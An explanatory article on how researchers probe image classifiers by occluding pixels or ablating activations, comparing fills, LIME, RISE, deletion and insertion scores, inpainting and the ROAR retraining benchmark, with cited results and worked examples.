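# Input occlusion and masking versus activation ablation in image models

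## What it means to remove part of an image or part of a network

Occlusion and ablation are ways to find out what a neural network's output depends on by removing something and comparing the output before and after. In occlusion, which many papers call masking, a researcher covers a region of an image and runs the model again. In ablation, the researcher leaves the image whole and overwrites the numbers that one component inside the network produces, while the rest of the computation runs as usual. Vision researchers usually study image classifiers, which take in a photograph and output a score for each class on a fixed list, such as breeds of dog or kinds of vehicle.

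Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the reasoning behind removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which holds that if two cases differ in only one circumstance and their outcomes differ, that circumstance contributed to the outcome. They found that 26 published methods for explaining model predictions rely on the same principle. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, illustrate it with a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. Covering the owner tests how much the prediction depends on a person being there, and covering the snout tests how much it depends on the snout. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) points out that engineers also use ablation scores to decide which components of a network to prune, so a misleading score can lead them to remove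 the wrong one.

Mill's method requires two cases that differ in only one respect. But most models, as Covert and colleagues note, need all of their inputs to make a prediction, so something has to replace whatever is removed. The second case then differs from the first in two respects, because the old content is gone and new content has been added.

### Filters and tokens

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of learned weights, often 3 by 3. The network slides each filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The next layer slides its own filters over these grids.

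Each of those sums needs a number in every cell, and no number can mark a cell as empty. Even zero represents a colour, which is black in raw pixel values, or a mid-grey if the software has first subtracted the average colour of the dataset, as it usually does. So a convolutional network cannot take an image with a part missing, only one with that part replaced by something else.

A region of zeroed pixels shrinks as the image passes through a convolutional network. Filter windows overlap, so a window centred just inside the region still covers some visible pixels and produces a non-zero output. With 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, the region loses one pixel on every side at each layer, so a blank square 16 pixels wide is gone after eight layers. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Designing BERT for Convolutional Networks* when they tried to train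 convolutional networks on partly hidden images. They switched to sparse convolution, which computes outputs only at visible positions.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted a way to mask inputs to networks that were already trained, and they had to carry the mask through every layer. They still needed a fill, because an abrupt step from image to zeros produced strong activations along the border, probably by triggering edge-sensitive filters. They therefore padded the border with averages of the neighbouring values.

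The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) first cuts the image into squares. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each square's pixels into a vector, the patch token, and the model adds to it a second vector that encodes the square's position. The sequence also includes a class token, a vector that starts out the same for every image. The classifier makes its prediction from this token's final state.

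Each layer then does two things. In the attention step, the layer computes for every token a set of weights over all the tokens, and uses them to form a weighted sum of information from across the image. In the second step a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. Neither step replaces the token's vector. Both add to it:

`new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output`

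A token's vector is a running sum from the first layer to the last, which researchers call the residual stream. Later layers take all their input from this sum, so changing one component's output changes the input of all the components after it.

Attention works with any number of tokens, so a researcher can remove an image region by leaving out its patch tokens, as Jain and colleagues did. The remaining tokens keep their position information. In vision, this is the closest method to actually deleting part of the input. However, it can remove only whole patches, and it cannot remove a component of the network.

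### Removing pixels

Occlusion has a simple formula:

`x' = (1 - m) * x + m * fill`

Here x is the original image and m is a mask of the same size that is 1 at every pixel to remove and 0 elsewhere. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the result keeps the original where m is 0 and uses the fill where m is 1. Common fills are black, grey, the dataset's average colour, random noise, a blurred copy of the region, and new content from a generative model.

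Under a test from Covert and colleagues, a method removes a region only if its output is the same for any two images that are identical outside that region. A black fill passes, although it may look stranger than a blurred or generated one. Covert and colleagues note that a blurred copy fails because large smooth shapes, such as mountains, remain visible. Generated content can pass the test and still mislead. Balasubramanian and Feizi observe that if a researcher covers a dog's snout, a generative model working from the surroundings will most likely paint a snout there.

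### Replacing activations

Inside the network, write a(x) for the activation, the number or vector that a component outputs on image x. Every kind of ablation overwrites a(x) with some other value v and lets the later layers run on from there. The methods differ only in v:

- Zero ablation: `v = 0`
- Mean ablation: `v = (a(x1) + ... + a(xn)) / n`, the average over a reference set of n images
- Resample ablation: `v = a(xr)`, where xr is an image drawn at random
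- Activation patching: `v = a(xs)`, where xs is a source image that the researcher has chosen

The score is then a difference, such as the loss (the model's error on its task) after the replacement minus the loss before. Resampling takes little extra work. For example, in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) ran a language model on batches of 25 inputs and shifted the activations by one input within each batch, so that each input received its neighbour's activations.

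*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) stresses the difference between mean and resample ablation. Mean ablation inserts the average activation once, while resample ablation inserts many real activations, one at a time, and averages their effects. It takes a fair number of samples for that average to become stable.

Both methods delete only the information that varies across the reference set and keep whatever is constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes this point for language models. If every reference image shows a dog, the average activation may still carry that information to the later layers, and the ablation tests only what distinguishes one dog picture from another.

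Activation patching uses this selectivity. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for language models, and it carries over directly to image models. The experimenter chooses two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the dog photograph with and without the owner, and makes one the source and the other the destination. The experimenter runs the model on the source image and saves its activations, then runs it on the destination image, replaces the chosen activations with the saved ones, and measures how far the output moves towards the source's.

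Copying a component's activation from the altered photograph into the intact one tests whether the component is necessary for the original prediction, while copying from the intact one into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore that prediction. A component can pass one test and fail the other. If a late component responds when either of two earlier ones does, restoring one of them is sufficient, but neither is necessary because corrupting only one changes nothing. If the late component needs both, corrupting either one disrupts the prediction, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

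### How far each replacement moves an activation

A small example shows how unequal the replacements are. Suppose a component outputs a single number, which is 4, 5 and 6 on three images. For resampling, each replacement is the output on an image drawn independently from the same three, so an image sometimes draws itself.

| Replacement | Squared change where the output was 4, 5, 6 | Average | Root-mean-square change |
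|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 16, 25, 36 | 25.67 | 5.07 |
| Mean (5) | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Resample (average over draws) | 1.67, 0.67, 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.15 |

Resampling moves an activation about 1.4 times as far as mean ablation does, measured by root-mean-square distance, and this ratio does not depend on the activation's mean or variance. For an activation with mean μ and variance σ², mean ablation replaces every value with μ, so the average squared change is σ². Resampling replaces each value with an independent draw from the same distribution. The variances of the original and the replacement add, so the average squared change is 2σ² and the root-mean-square distance is √2 times as large. The same ratio holds for vectors because squared distances add across their entries.

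For zero ablation, the average squared change is μ² + σ², here 25 + 0.67. Nearly all of it comes from the mean activation μ, which is the same for every image and so cannot help distinguish one from another. If a component's mean output is zero, zero and mean ablation are the same operation.

A replacement value further from a unit's usual activations does not always do more damage, however. In convolutional networks that classified CIFAR-10 images, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zeroing significantly less harmful than inserting the mean. This is probably because many such networks clip negative values to zero, so their units often output zero and rarely output the mean. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) also reports less damage from zeros, in an experiment that kept only the parts of a transformer that seemed to matter for a prediction and replaced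 the rest. The prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros and in 3 per cent with resampled values. Much of the discarded components' output had lowered the score of the predicted answer, and zeroing removed that effect.

### Out of distribution

An image is out of distribution for a model if it is unlike the images in the model's training data. A photograph with a flat grey square in it is usually out of distribution, because photographs seldom contain perfectly uniform squares with sharp borders. A classifier may then respond to the square itself, which is one source of the distortion that Jain and colleagues call missingness bias.

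An activation is out of distribution if it is unlike the values that occur when the model processes ordinary images. In the example above, zero lies far outside the range from 4 to 6. The average can also be out of distribution. For example, a component that outputs 0 on two images and 15 on a third has an average of 5, which it never produces. A resampled activation has occurred on a real image, but it is now combined with activations from a different image. That combination may be out of distribution even though each activation on its own is not.

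How far zero ablation takes a network out of distribution depends on how the network was trained. McGrath and colleagues describe zero ablation as typically out of distribution for networks trained without randomly skipping layers, which implies that it is less so for networks trained with it. The problem can spread through the shared residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task could give later, relevant components unfamiliar inputs, which would make the irrelevant one look important. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) report this kind of overstatement for register tokens, which are extra learned vectors that don't correspond to any place in the image.

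### Lost information or a strange replacement

In any occlusion or ablation experiment, a drop in performance can come partly from the loss of information and partly from the strangeness of the replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat one input as if it were another, or it can produce a mixture of signals that no training input produced.

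Li and Janson also estimated how much of the measured damage comes from spoofing, where the inserted value misleads later layers. Zero, mean and resample ablation all insert a value that carries no information about the current input, so each removes all of the component's information about it. If another constant does less harm, lost information cannot explain the difference. Li and Janson therefore searched for the least harmful constant in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that the model had to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11.1 per cent of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that under resampling and 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation. Even under mean ablation, which did the least damage of the three, about two thirds of the measured importance was spoofing. The true share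 could be higher, because the best constant may still mislead later layers a little. This is one task in one small text model, and the proportions in an image model could be quite different.

Ablation can also understate how much a component matters in the intact network, because other components may compensate when it is removed. McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model and found cases where a later layer increased its contribution and partly made up for the missing layer.

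Kousar and Zia frame the question for image models in terms of the residual stream. Mean ablation adds a vector to the stream equal to the average activation minus the actual one. The damage may come from what this vector removes, or the stream may be so fragile at that point that adding any vector of the same size would cause similar damage.

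## Covering image regions with grey squares and random masks

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier locates the object in a photograph or only uses its surroundings. Their model was an eight-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes). They covered each part of a test image in turn with a grey square and ran the network each time. For each position of the square, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the activity of one feature map (the grid of outputs from a single filter) in the fifth layer.

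Plotted by position, the drop in probability gives an attribution map, which scores each image region by how much it contributed to the prediction:

`score(p) = f(x) - f(x with the square at p)`

Here f is the probability of the class and p is the position of the square.

In Zeiler and Fergus's first example, a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead if the ball was still visible. In their second, a photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the prediction depended most on a wheel. In their third, a photograph of several objects, the most active map responded to faces, but the prediction depended on a dog. The most active feature map therefore does not reliably indicate what the prediction depends on.

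They concluded that the network does locate objects. Three images is a small sample, but the method includes a rough control. The square has the same size and colour everywhere, so if the probability falls only when the square covers the dog, the grey colour can't fully explain the drop.

The control is imperfect because a grey square changes the classifier's output even when it doesn't cover the object. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) slid a 53-pixel-wide square across 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When the square lay outside the box marking the object, the classifier's probability still changed by 0.09 on average. The change was 0.04 when the square was filled by an inpainting model, which generates content to match the surroundings.

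In a second experiment, Zeiler and Fergus covered the same facial part in five photographs of dogs and checked whether the network's features changed in the same direction across the dogs. In the fifth layer, the changes were more consistent when they covered an eye or the nose (0.067 to 0.079 on their measure, where lower is more consistent) than when they covered random parts of the dog (0.107). By the seventh layer, the difference had almost disappeared.

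### LIME: switching segments on and off

A sliding square tests one region at a time, and its outline has nothing to do with the contents of the image. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that covers several irregular regions at once and works out afterwards how much each one mattered. For images it runs as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A common setting is 50.
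2. Draw a random list z of zeros and ones, one for each superpixel. Grey out the superpixels that have a zero, run the classifier, and record the class probability f(z).
3. Repeat, often 1,000 times, and give each altered image a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original: `weight = exp(-D^2 / s^2)`, where s sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model `g(z) = w1*z1 + w2*z2 + ...` that makes the weighted sum of `(f(z) - g(z))^2` as small as possible.

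The fitted coefficients w are the attribution map. To keep it readable, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only a fixed number of superpixels to have a non-zero coefficient. They choose these superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of the chosen superpixels.

They also describe two cases where the method fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain that label. And if the classifier's response is far from linear even near the original image, no linear model will describe it well. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered images and reporting that with the explanation.

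The grey fill also skews the classifier's predictions. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs, with 500 altered copies of each. For about a fifth of the 100,000 greyed-out images, the classifier's top prediction was jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). When the segments were inpainted instead, the top predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes. Many greyed-out images also had a near-zero probability for the correct class whichever segments were missing, so LIME's linear model had little variation to fit. In such cases, the map could change when only the random masks were redrawn.

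*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) still uses the same steps to explain a document image classifier, filling the covered regions with a reference colour.

### RISE: averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, did without both the segmentation and the linear model. Their method has four steps:

1. Make a coarse grid, 7 by 7 in their experiments, and set each cell to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden) with equal probability.
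2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random offset. The result is a mask M with soft edges and values between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which dims the hidden areas to zero, and record the class probability.
4. After N masks, score each pixel i by adding up the masks, weighted by the class probabilities:

`score(i) = [f(x*M1)*M1(i) + ... + f(x*MN)*MN(i)] / (N * average mask value)`

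The coarse grid helps because an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 possible on-off masks, far too many to sample well pixel by pixel. It also avoids scattered changes to single pixels, which can swing a classifier's output by themselves. Even with the coarse grid, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one convolutional network, VGG16, and 8,000 for another, ResNet-50.

Covert and colleagues point out that, apart from the soft edges, the score is the average prediction over all masks that leave the pixel visible. For example, suppose a photograph has four regions: a dog's face, its body, a ball and some grass. The probability of "dog" is 0.1 when neither the face nor the body is visible. Showing the face adds 0.6, and showing the body adds 0.2. Each mask shows two regions.

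| Visible regions | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Face, body | 0.9 |
| Face, ball | 0.7 |
| Face, grass | 0.7 |
| Body, ball | 0.3 |
| Body, grass | 0.3 |
| Ball, grass | 0.1 |

The face is visible in the first three masks, so its score is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.77. The body scores 0.50, and the ball and the grass score 0.37 each. The ball and the grass contribute nothing to the prediction, yet their scores are well above zero because most of the masks that showed them also showed the face or the body. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other regions in the same image.

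With too few masks, the ranking of regions can be wrong. If the only three masks left visible the face and ball, the body and grass, and the ball and grass, the formula would divide each region's sum by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The ball would score (0.7 + 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.53 and the face 0.7 / 1.5 = 0.47, so the ball would rank as the most important region just because it was visible twice.

### Deletion and insertion scores

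Different methods often produce quite different maps for the same prediction, and there is no correct map to compare them with. One check is whether a map highlights the object that a person has outlined. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, so this check would penalise a map that correctly marked the road. They propose two scores that use only the classifier's own output.

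For the deletion score, the researcher removes pixels from most to least important and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve. If the map ranks the pixels well, the probability falls quickly and the area is small. For the insertion score, the researcher starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order. A good ranking makes the probability rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

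Petsiuk and colleagues obtained these averages on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. Grad-CAM builds its map from activations and gradients, so it is the only method here that needs access to the network's internals.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

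The fill affects these scores too. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier could mistake an oval patch of image revealed on a plain canvas for a balloon. They therefore began insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges and gave higher scores for every method. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value because a good classifier can often use the surroundings to compensate for a small blurred area.

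Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, trace deletion back to work by Samek and colleagues in 2015. Like that work, they remove at most 15 per cent of the pixels, because the image looks less like a real photograph as more pixels are removed. They also use a variant that removes the least important pixels first, where a good map keeps the probability high for as long as possible. With the same fill, this variant produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, because restoring the k most important pixels gives the same image as removing all the others.

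LIME, RISE and the sliding square measure how a classifier reacts to covered pixels, and all of these scores, including the deletion score, test the resulting maps in the same way. This is a weakness because a map could score well because it predicts how the classifier responds to the fill.

Agarwal and Nguyen modified the sliding square and LIME to fill removed regions with an inpainting model, but still computed the deletion score, where lower is better, by setting pixels to zero. The inpainted versions scored better, 0.177 against 0.200 for the sliding square and 0.117 against 0.136 for LIME, so their advantage did not come from using the same fill as the test. The ordinary grey square barely beat random maps on ImageNet, at 0.200 against 0.208, and was worse than random on the scene dataset Places365, at 0.256 against 0.215.

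Both scores are still in regular use. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses them to compare attribution methods for vision transformers. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area and reports results for two fills, because earlier work had found the scores sensitive to such choices.

### Which fill removes the most?

Covering a black sheep with black changes the image very little. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) note in *GANMEX* that uniform fills hide the importance of regions already close to the fill colour. Blur mainly removes fine detail, so it exaggerates the importance of that detail.

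Agarwal and Nguyen compared fills directly by taking 1,000 photographs of birds, outlining each bird with a segmentation model, and replacing everything inside the outline. They then counted how often the classifier Inception-v3 still named the right species.

| Fill inside the bird's outline | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
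| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring is a poor way to remove a bird from a photograph. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs from their main ImageNet sample, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32. Covering the bird with grey leaves a bird-shaped silhouette, which may be why grey does worse than inpainting.

The figure for noise is harder to interpret, because it may reflect either lost information or the strangeness of the noise.

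Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, ran a test that comes closer to isolating the disturbance. They removed randomly chosen pixels from 1,000 photographs, which they reasoned should leave the object recognisable, and measured the probability of the correct class. Filling the gaps with either of two generative models kept that probability higher than using the dataset mean, blur, noise or a local average. This favours generated fills, though a generative model that reconstructs the missing part of the object will also keep the probability high.

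### Maps and rankings that change with the fill

Chang and colleagues also measured how the fill affects the finished map. Their method, FIDO, searches for the smallest region that keeps the class score high when everything outside it is replaced. They ran it with six fills on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and judged the results in two ways. Localisation error is the share of images where a box around the marked region doesn't match the box that people drew around the object. For the saliency metric, they cropped each image to the marked region's box and enlarged the crop. The score is better when the box is small and the classifier still recognises the object in the crop.

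| Fill | Localisation error (lower is better) | Saliency metric (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Generative adversarial network | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The last two rows are different kinds of inpainting model. The adversarial network is by far the best on the saliency metric but the worst on localisation, where a fixed box in the centre of the image does better, at 46.9 per cent. Chang and colleagues explain that FIDO looks for a small sufficient region, which need not fill the box a person would draw. Shih and colleagues argue that the marked region depends heavily on what the generator can reconstruct, so the map may reflect the generator more than the classifier.

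The fill can also determine which attribution method looks best. Gevaert and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues in which scores differed greatly depending on whether the fill was zeros or noise. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a larger scale, with over 15 attribution methods and 11 fills on ResNet-50. The ranking of methods by deletion score changed substantially between fills, and the same instability appeared in a vision transformer.

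They also showed that this happens even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of pixel values. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the output by its weight times its value, which is 0.3 for the first pixel and 0.9 for the second, so the second looks more important. If random noise between 0 and 1 is added instead, the average change depends only on the pixel's weight. It is 1.5 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so the first looks more important.

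Picard and colleagues proved that, for a linear model, occlusion, RISE and two gradient methods give the best possible deletion score when deleted pixels are set to zero. When noise is added to the pixels instead, plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, score best. A researcher could therefore favour either group by choosing how pixels are deleted.

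Rankings by insertion score were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that this was because the score relied heavily on unusual images. They measured how unusual each altered image was by comparing the model's internal features with those of the nearest training image. On average, about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images closer to ordinary ones. Insertion starts with a completely filled image, so the map that returns the model to familiar inputs in the fewest steps scores highest, whatever the fill. Stable rankings therefore don't prove that a score measures what the classifier uses.

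Picard and colleagues found a trade-off among the standard fills, in which those that removed more information also produced stranger images. No standard fill was neutral, since the classifier confidently predicted particular classes for most images made only of fill. They proposed optimising a fill image for each model so that the features entering the model's last layer are as close to zero as possible. This gave a better trade-off than the standard fills, although the optimisation is not guaranteed to find the best image.

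### Diffusion inpainting

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, showed that deleting randomly chosen pixels, blurring them or setting them to the mean colour changed classifiers' predictions on photographs whose content was still mostly visible. Scores based on these fills therefore often failed to distinguish real attribution maps from random ones.

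Their alternative uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to repaint the 10 to 50 per cent of the image that a map ranks highest. The prompt names the classifier's second choice, such as another breed if the photograph shows a dog. The map gets credit only if the prediction changes to the second choice, and gets more if a new map for that class highlights the repainted area or areas that already supported that class.

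For VGG, the average gap between real and random maps, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.55 with inpainting, 0.42 with blur, 0.18 with deletion and 0.10 with the mean colour. For a vision transformer, blur and the mean colour did about as well as inpainting. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer handles unusual images better.

For convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first with all three simple fills, while Grad-CAM or a related method called FullGrad ranked first in the inpainting test. SmoothGrad's maps are scattered across the image, so deleting the highest-ranked pixels produces a speckled picture. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the speckle itself changes the prediction, which would explain SmoothGrad's high scores.

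Twenty-two people also chose between maps in cases where the tests disagreed, and they strongly preferred the ones that the inpainting test had ranked higher. This is weaker evidence, because people can judge whether a map looks sensible but not whether the classifier used those pixels. The inpainting test works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw reliably, which were 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 for ResNet-50 and VGG.

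### Redundant regions

Even with a perfect fill, covering one region at a time can miss regions that affect the prediction. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the probability of "dog" is 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Covering either dog alone changes nothing, so the sliding square gives both a score of zero, although covering both would lower the probability to 0.1.

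This happens because occlusion measures only what a region adds when everything else is present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single combination of regions. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what a region adds over every order in which the regions could appear. In this example, a dog adds 0.8 if it appears before the other dog and nothing if it appears after, so each dog's Shapley value is 0.4.

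Random masks also help, because they sometimes hide both dogs. If the photograph has two background regions and each mask shows two of the four regions, as in the earlier RISE example, each dog scores 0.9 and each background region scores 0.63.

Computing exact Shapley values is rarely practical, since 50 superpixels have about 10^15 combinations. A larger square can cover two redundant parts together if they are close to each other, but it gives a coarser map. Redundancy also affects deletion curves. In the image with two dogs, the probability stays at 0.9 after the first dog is removed and drops only when the second is removed too. So if covering a region doesn't change the output, the classifier can do without that region when the rest of the image is intact, but it may still use it.

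### Inpainting can put the evidence back

A generative model that fills in a covered region can redraw the covered object, as with the dog's snout mentioned earlier. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey square over part of a freight car reduced the probability of "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39. When their inpainting model filled the same square, it completed the car, and the probability fell less. The smaller drop may be due partly to the more natural image and partly to the restored car.

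Agarwal and Nguyen also tried the reverse, keeping a bird and using the model to fill in everything around it. The generated backgrounds contained feathers and beaks.

Inpainting can fail completely when a classifier relies on the background. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. If a researcher removes the snow, the inpainting model uses the rest of the scene to fill the gap with more snow. If the researcher removes the dog, the model fills that space with snow too. The classifier's score stays high in both cases, so the experiment doesn't reveal that the prediction depends on the snow.

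Cohen and colleagues name a different class in the prompt so that Stable Diffusion does not repaint the original object, but this changes what the test measures. The prediction may switch because the evidence for the first class has gone, or because Stable Diffusion has added strong evidence for the second. They stop at half of the image because beyond that, Stable Diffusion often produces the second class by adding another object.

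## Removing pixels and retraining the model

A deletion score tests a classifier on altered images it was not trained on, so a fall in accuracy may come from the fill rather than the lost content. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed training a new classifier on images altered in the same way and testing that one instead. They argue that a fill is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it as uninformative. If a classifier trained with the fill still makes more mistakes, the missing pixels probably mattered.

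Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Use the attribution method under test to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
3. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10 per cent of pixels with the mean value of each colour channel.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
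5. Repeat with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels, and train five classifiers from different random starting points each time.

The best attribution method is the one whose removals lower the accuracy most. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They also ran a version that keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest, but it gave similar accuracy for most methods, so it was less useful for comparing them. Together, the two versions used 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks.

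Retraining made a large difference even when pixels were removed at random. With 90 per cent of the pixels gone, the original ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent, but a classifier retrained on images with missing pixels reached 63.5 per cent, recovering about five sixths of the drop.

The table shows the accuracy of classifiers retrained on images with 90 per cent of their pixels removed. The gradient measures how strongly a small change in a pixel affects the class score. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, and guided backpropagation passes only positive signals back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

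| Pixel ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

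The three basic methods did worse than random rankings and an edge filter, neither of which uses the model. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. On Food-101, when the 90 per cent of pixels that ordinary SmoothGrad ranked highest were removed, the retrained model still reached 83.1 per cent accuracy, only slightly below the 84.5 per cent for whole images.

Researchers still use ROAR. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as computationally demanding but among the more defensible tests of an attribution method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing half the pixels, chosen by its new method, lowered the retrained model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30 per cent. It concludes that the method finds the features essential to the model's decisions. That conclusion holds only if the retrained model's accuracy shows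 which features the original model used.

### A new model can use what the old one ignored

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network has the same architecture as the original but is a different model. They reason that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy stays the same, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information. In the earlier photograph with two dogs, if the map marks only one dog, the new classifier can still learn from the other. Removing different fractions of the pixels helps distinguish these cases, because accuracy falls sharply once the last copy of the information is removed.

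In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that an attribution map describes what one model learned, which may not include every useful feature in the data. Retraining fits a new model to the remaining data, including features the first model never used.

They also identify a problem with negative scores. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "husky" and "malamute", and both start with a score of 0, so each has a probability of 0.5. A patch of thick fur adds 1 to the husky score and 2 to the malamute score. The probability of "husky" falls to 0.27, so the fur gets a negative attribution for that class. In a larger dataset, the same fur is good evidence that the photograph shows a dog rather than a car. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it leaves the fur in place, and the new classifier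 can learn from it.

Cai and colleagues illustrate this with integrated gradients. When they removed 90 per cent of the pixels, ranked by the absolute value of their scores, accuracy was 6 per cent lower than with random removal. Hooker and colleagues had similarly found that the basic methods did slightly better than random when their scores were squared, which discards the sign. Negative scores may also explain part of SmoothGrad's odd result on Food-101. The pixels left in each image were the tenth with the lowest scores, and these may have included pixels on the food itself with strongly negative scores.

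### The shape of the mask can reveal the class

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that a new classifier can also learn from which pixels were removed. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and an attribution map marks the object perfectly. ROAR covers the object with grey in every image, but the new classifier can use the position of the grey area to give the right answer. Its accuracy therefore stays at 100 per cent, and the perfect map gets the worst possible score.

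Rong and colleagues describe this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x' the altered image, then:

`I(x';C) = I(C;x'|M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M|x')`

The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. On the right, `I(C;x'|M)` is the information about the class that the altered image adds once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. `I(C;M)` is the information about the class in the shape of the mask. `I(C;M|x')` is the information about the class that the mask adds once the altered image is known.

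In the left-or-right example, the class carries one bit of information. The first term on the right is 0 because the background contains no information about the class. The second is 1 because the mask fully determines the class. The third is 0 because the grey area is visible in the altered image, so knowing the mask adds no information. The total is one bit, all of it from the mask.
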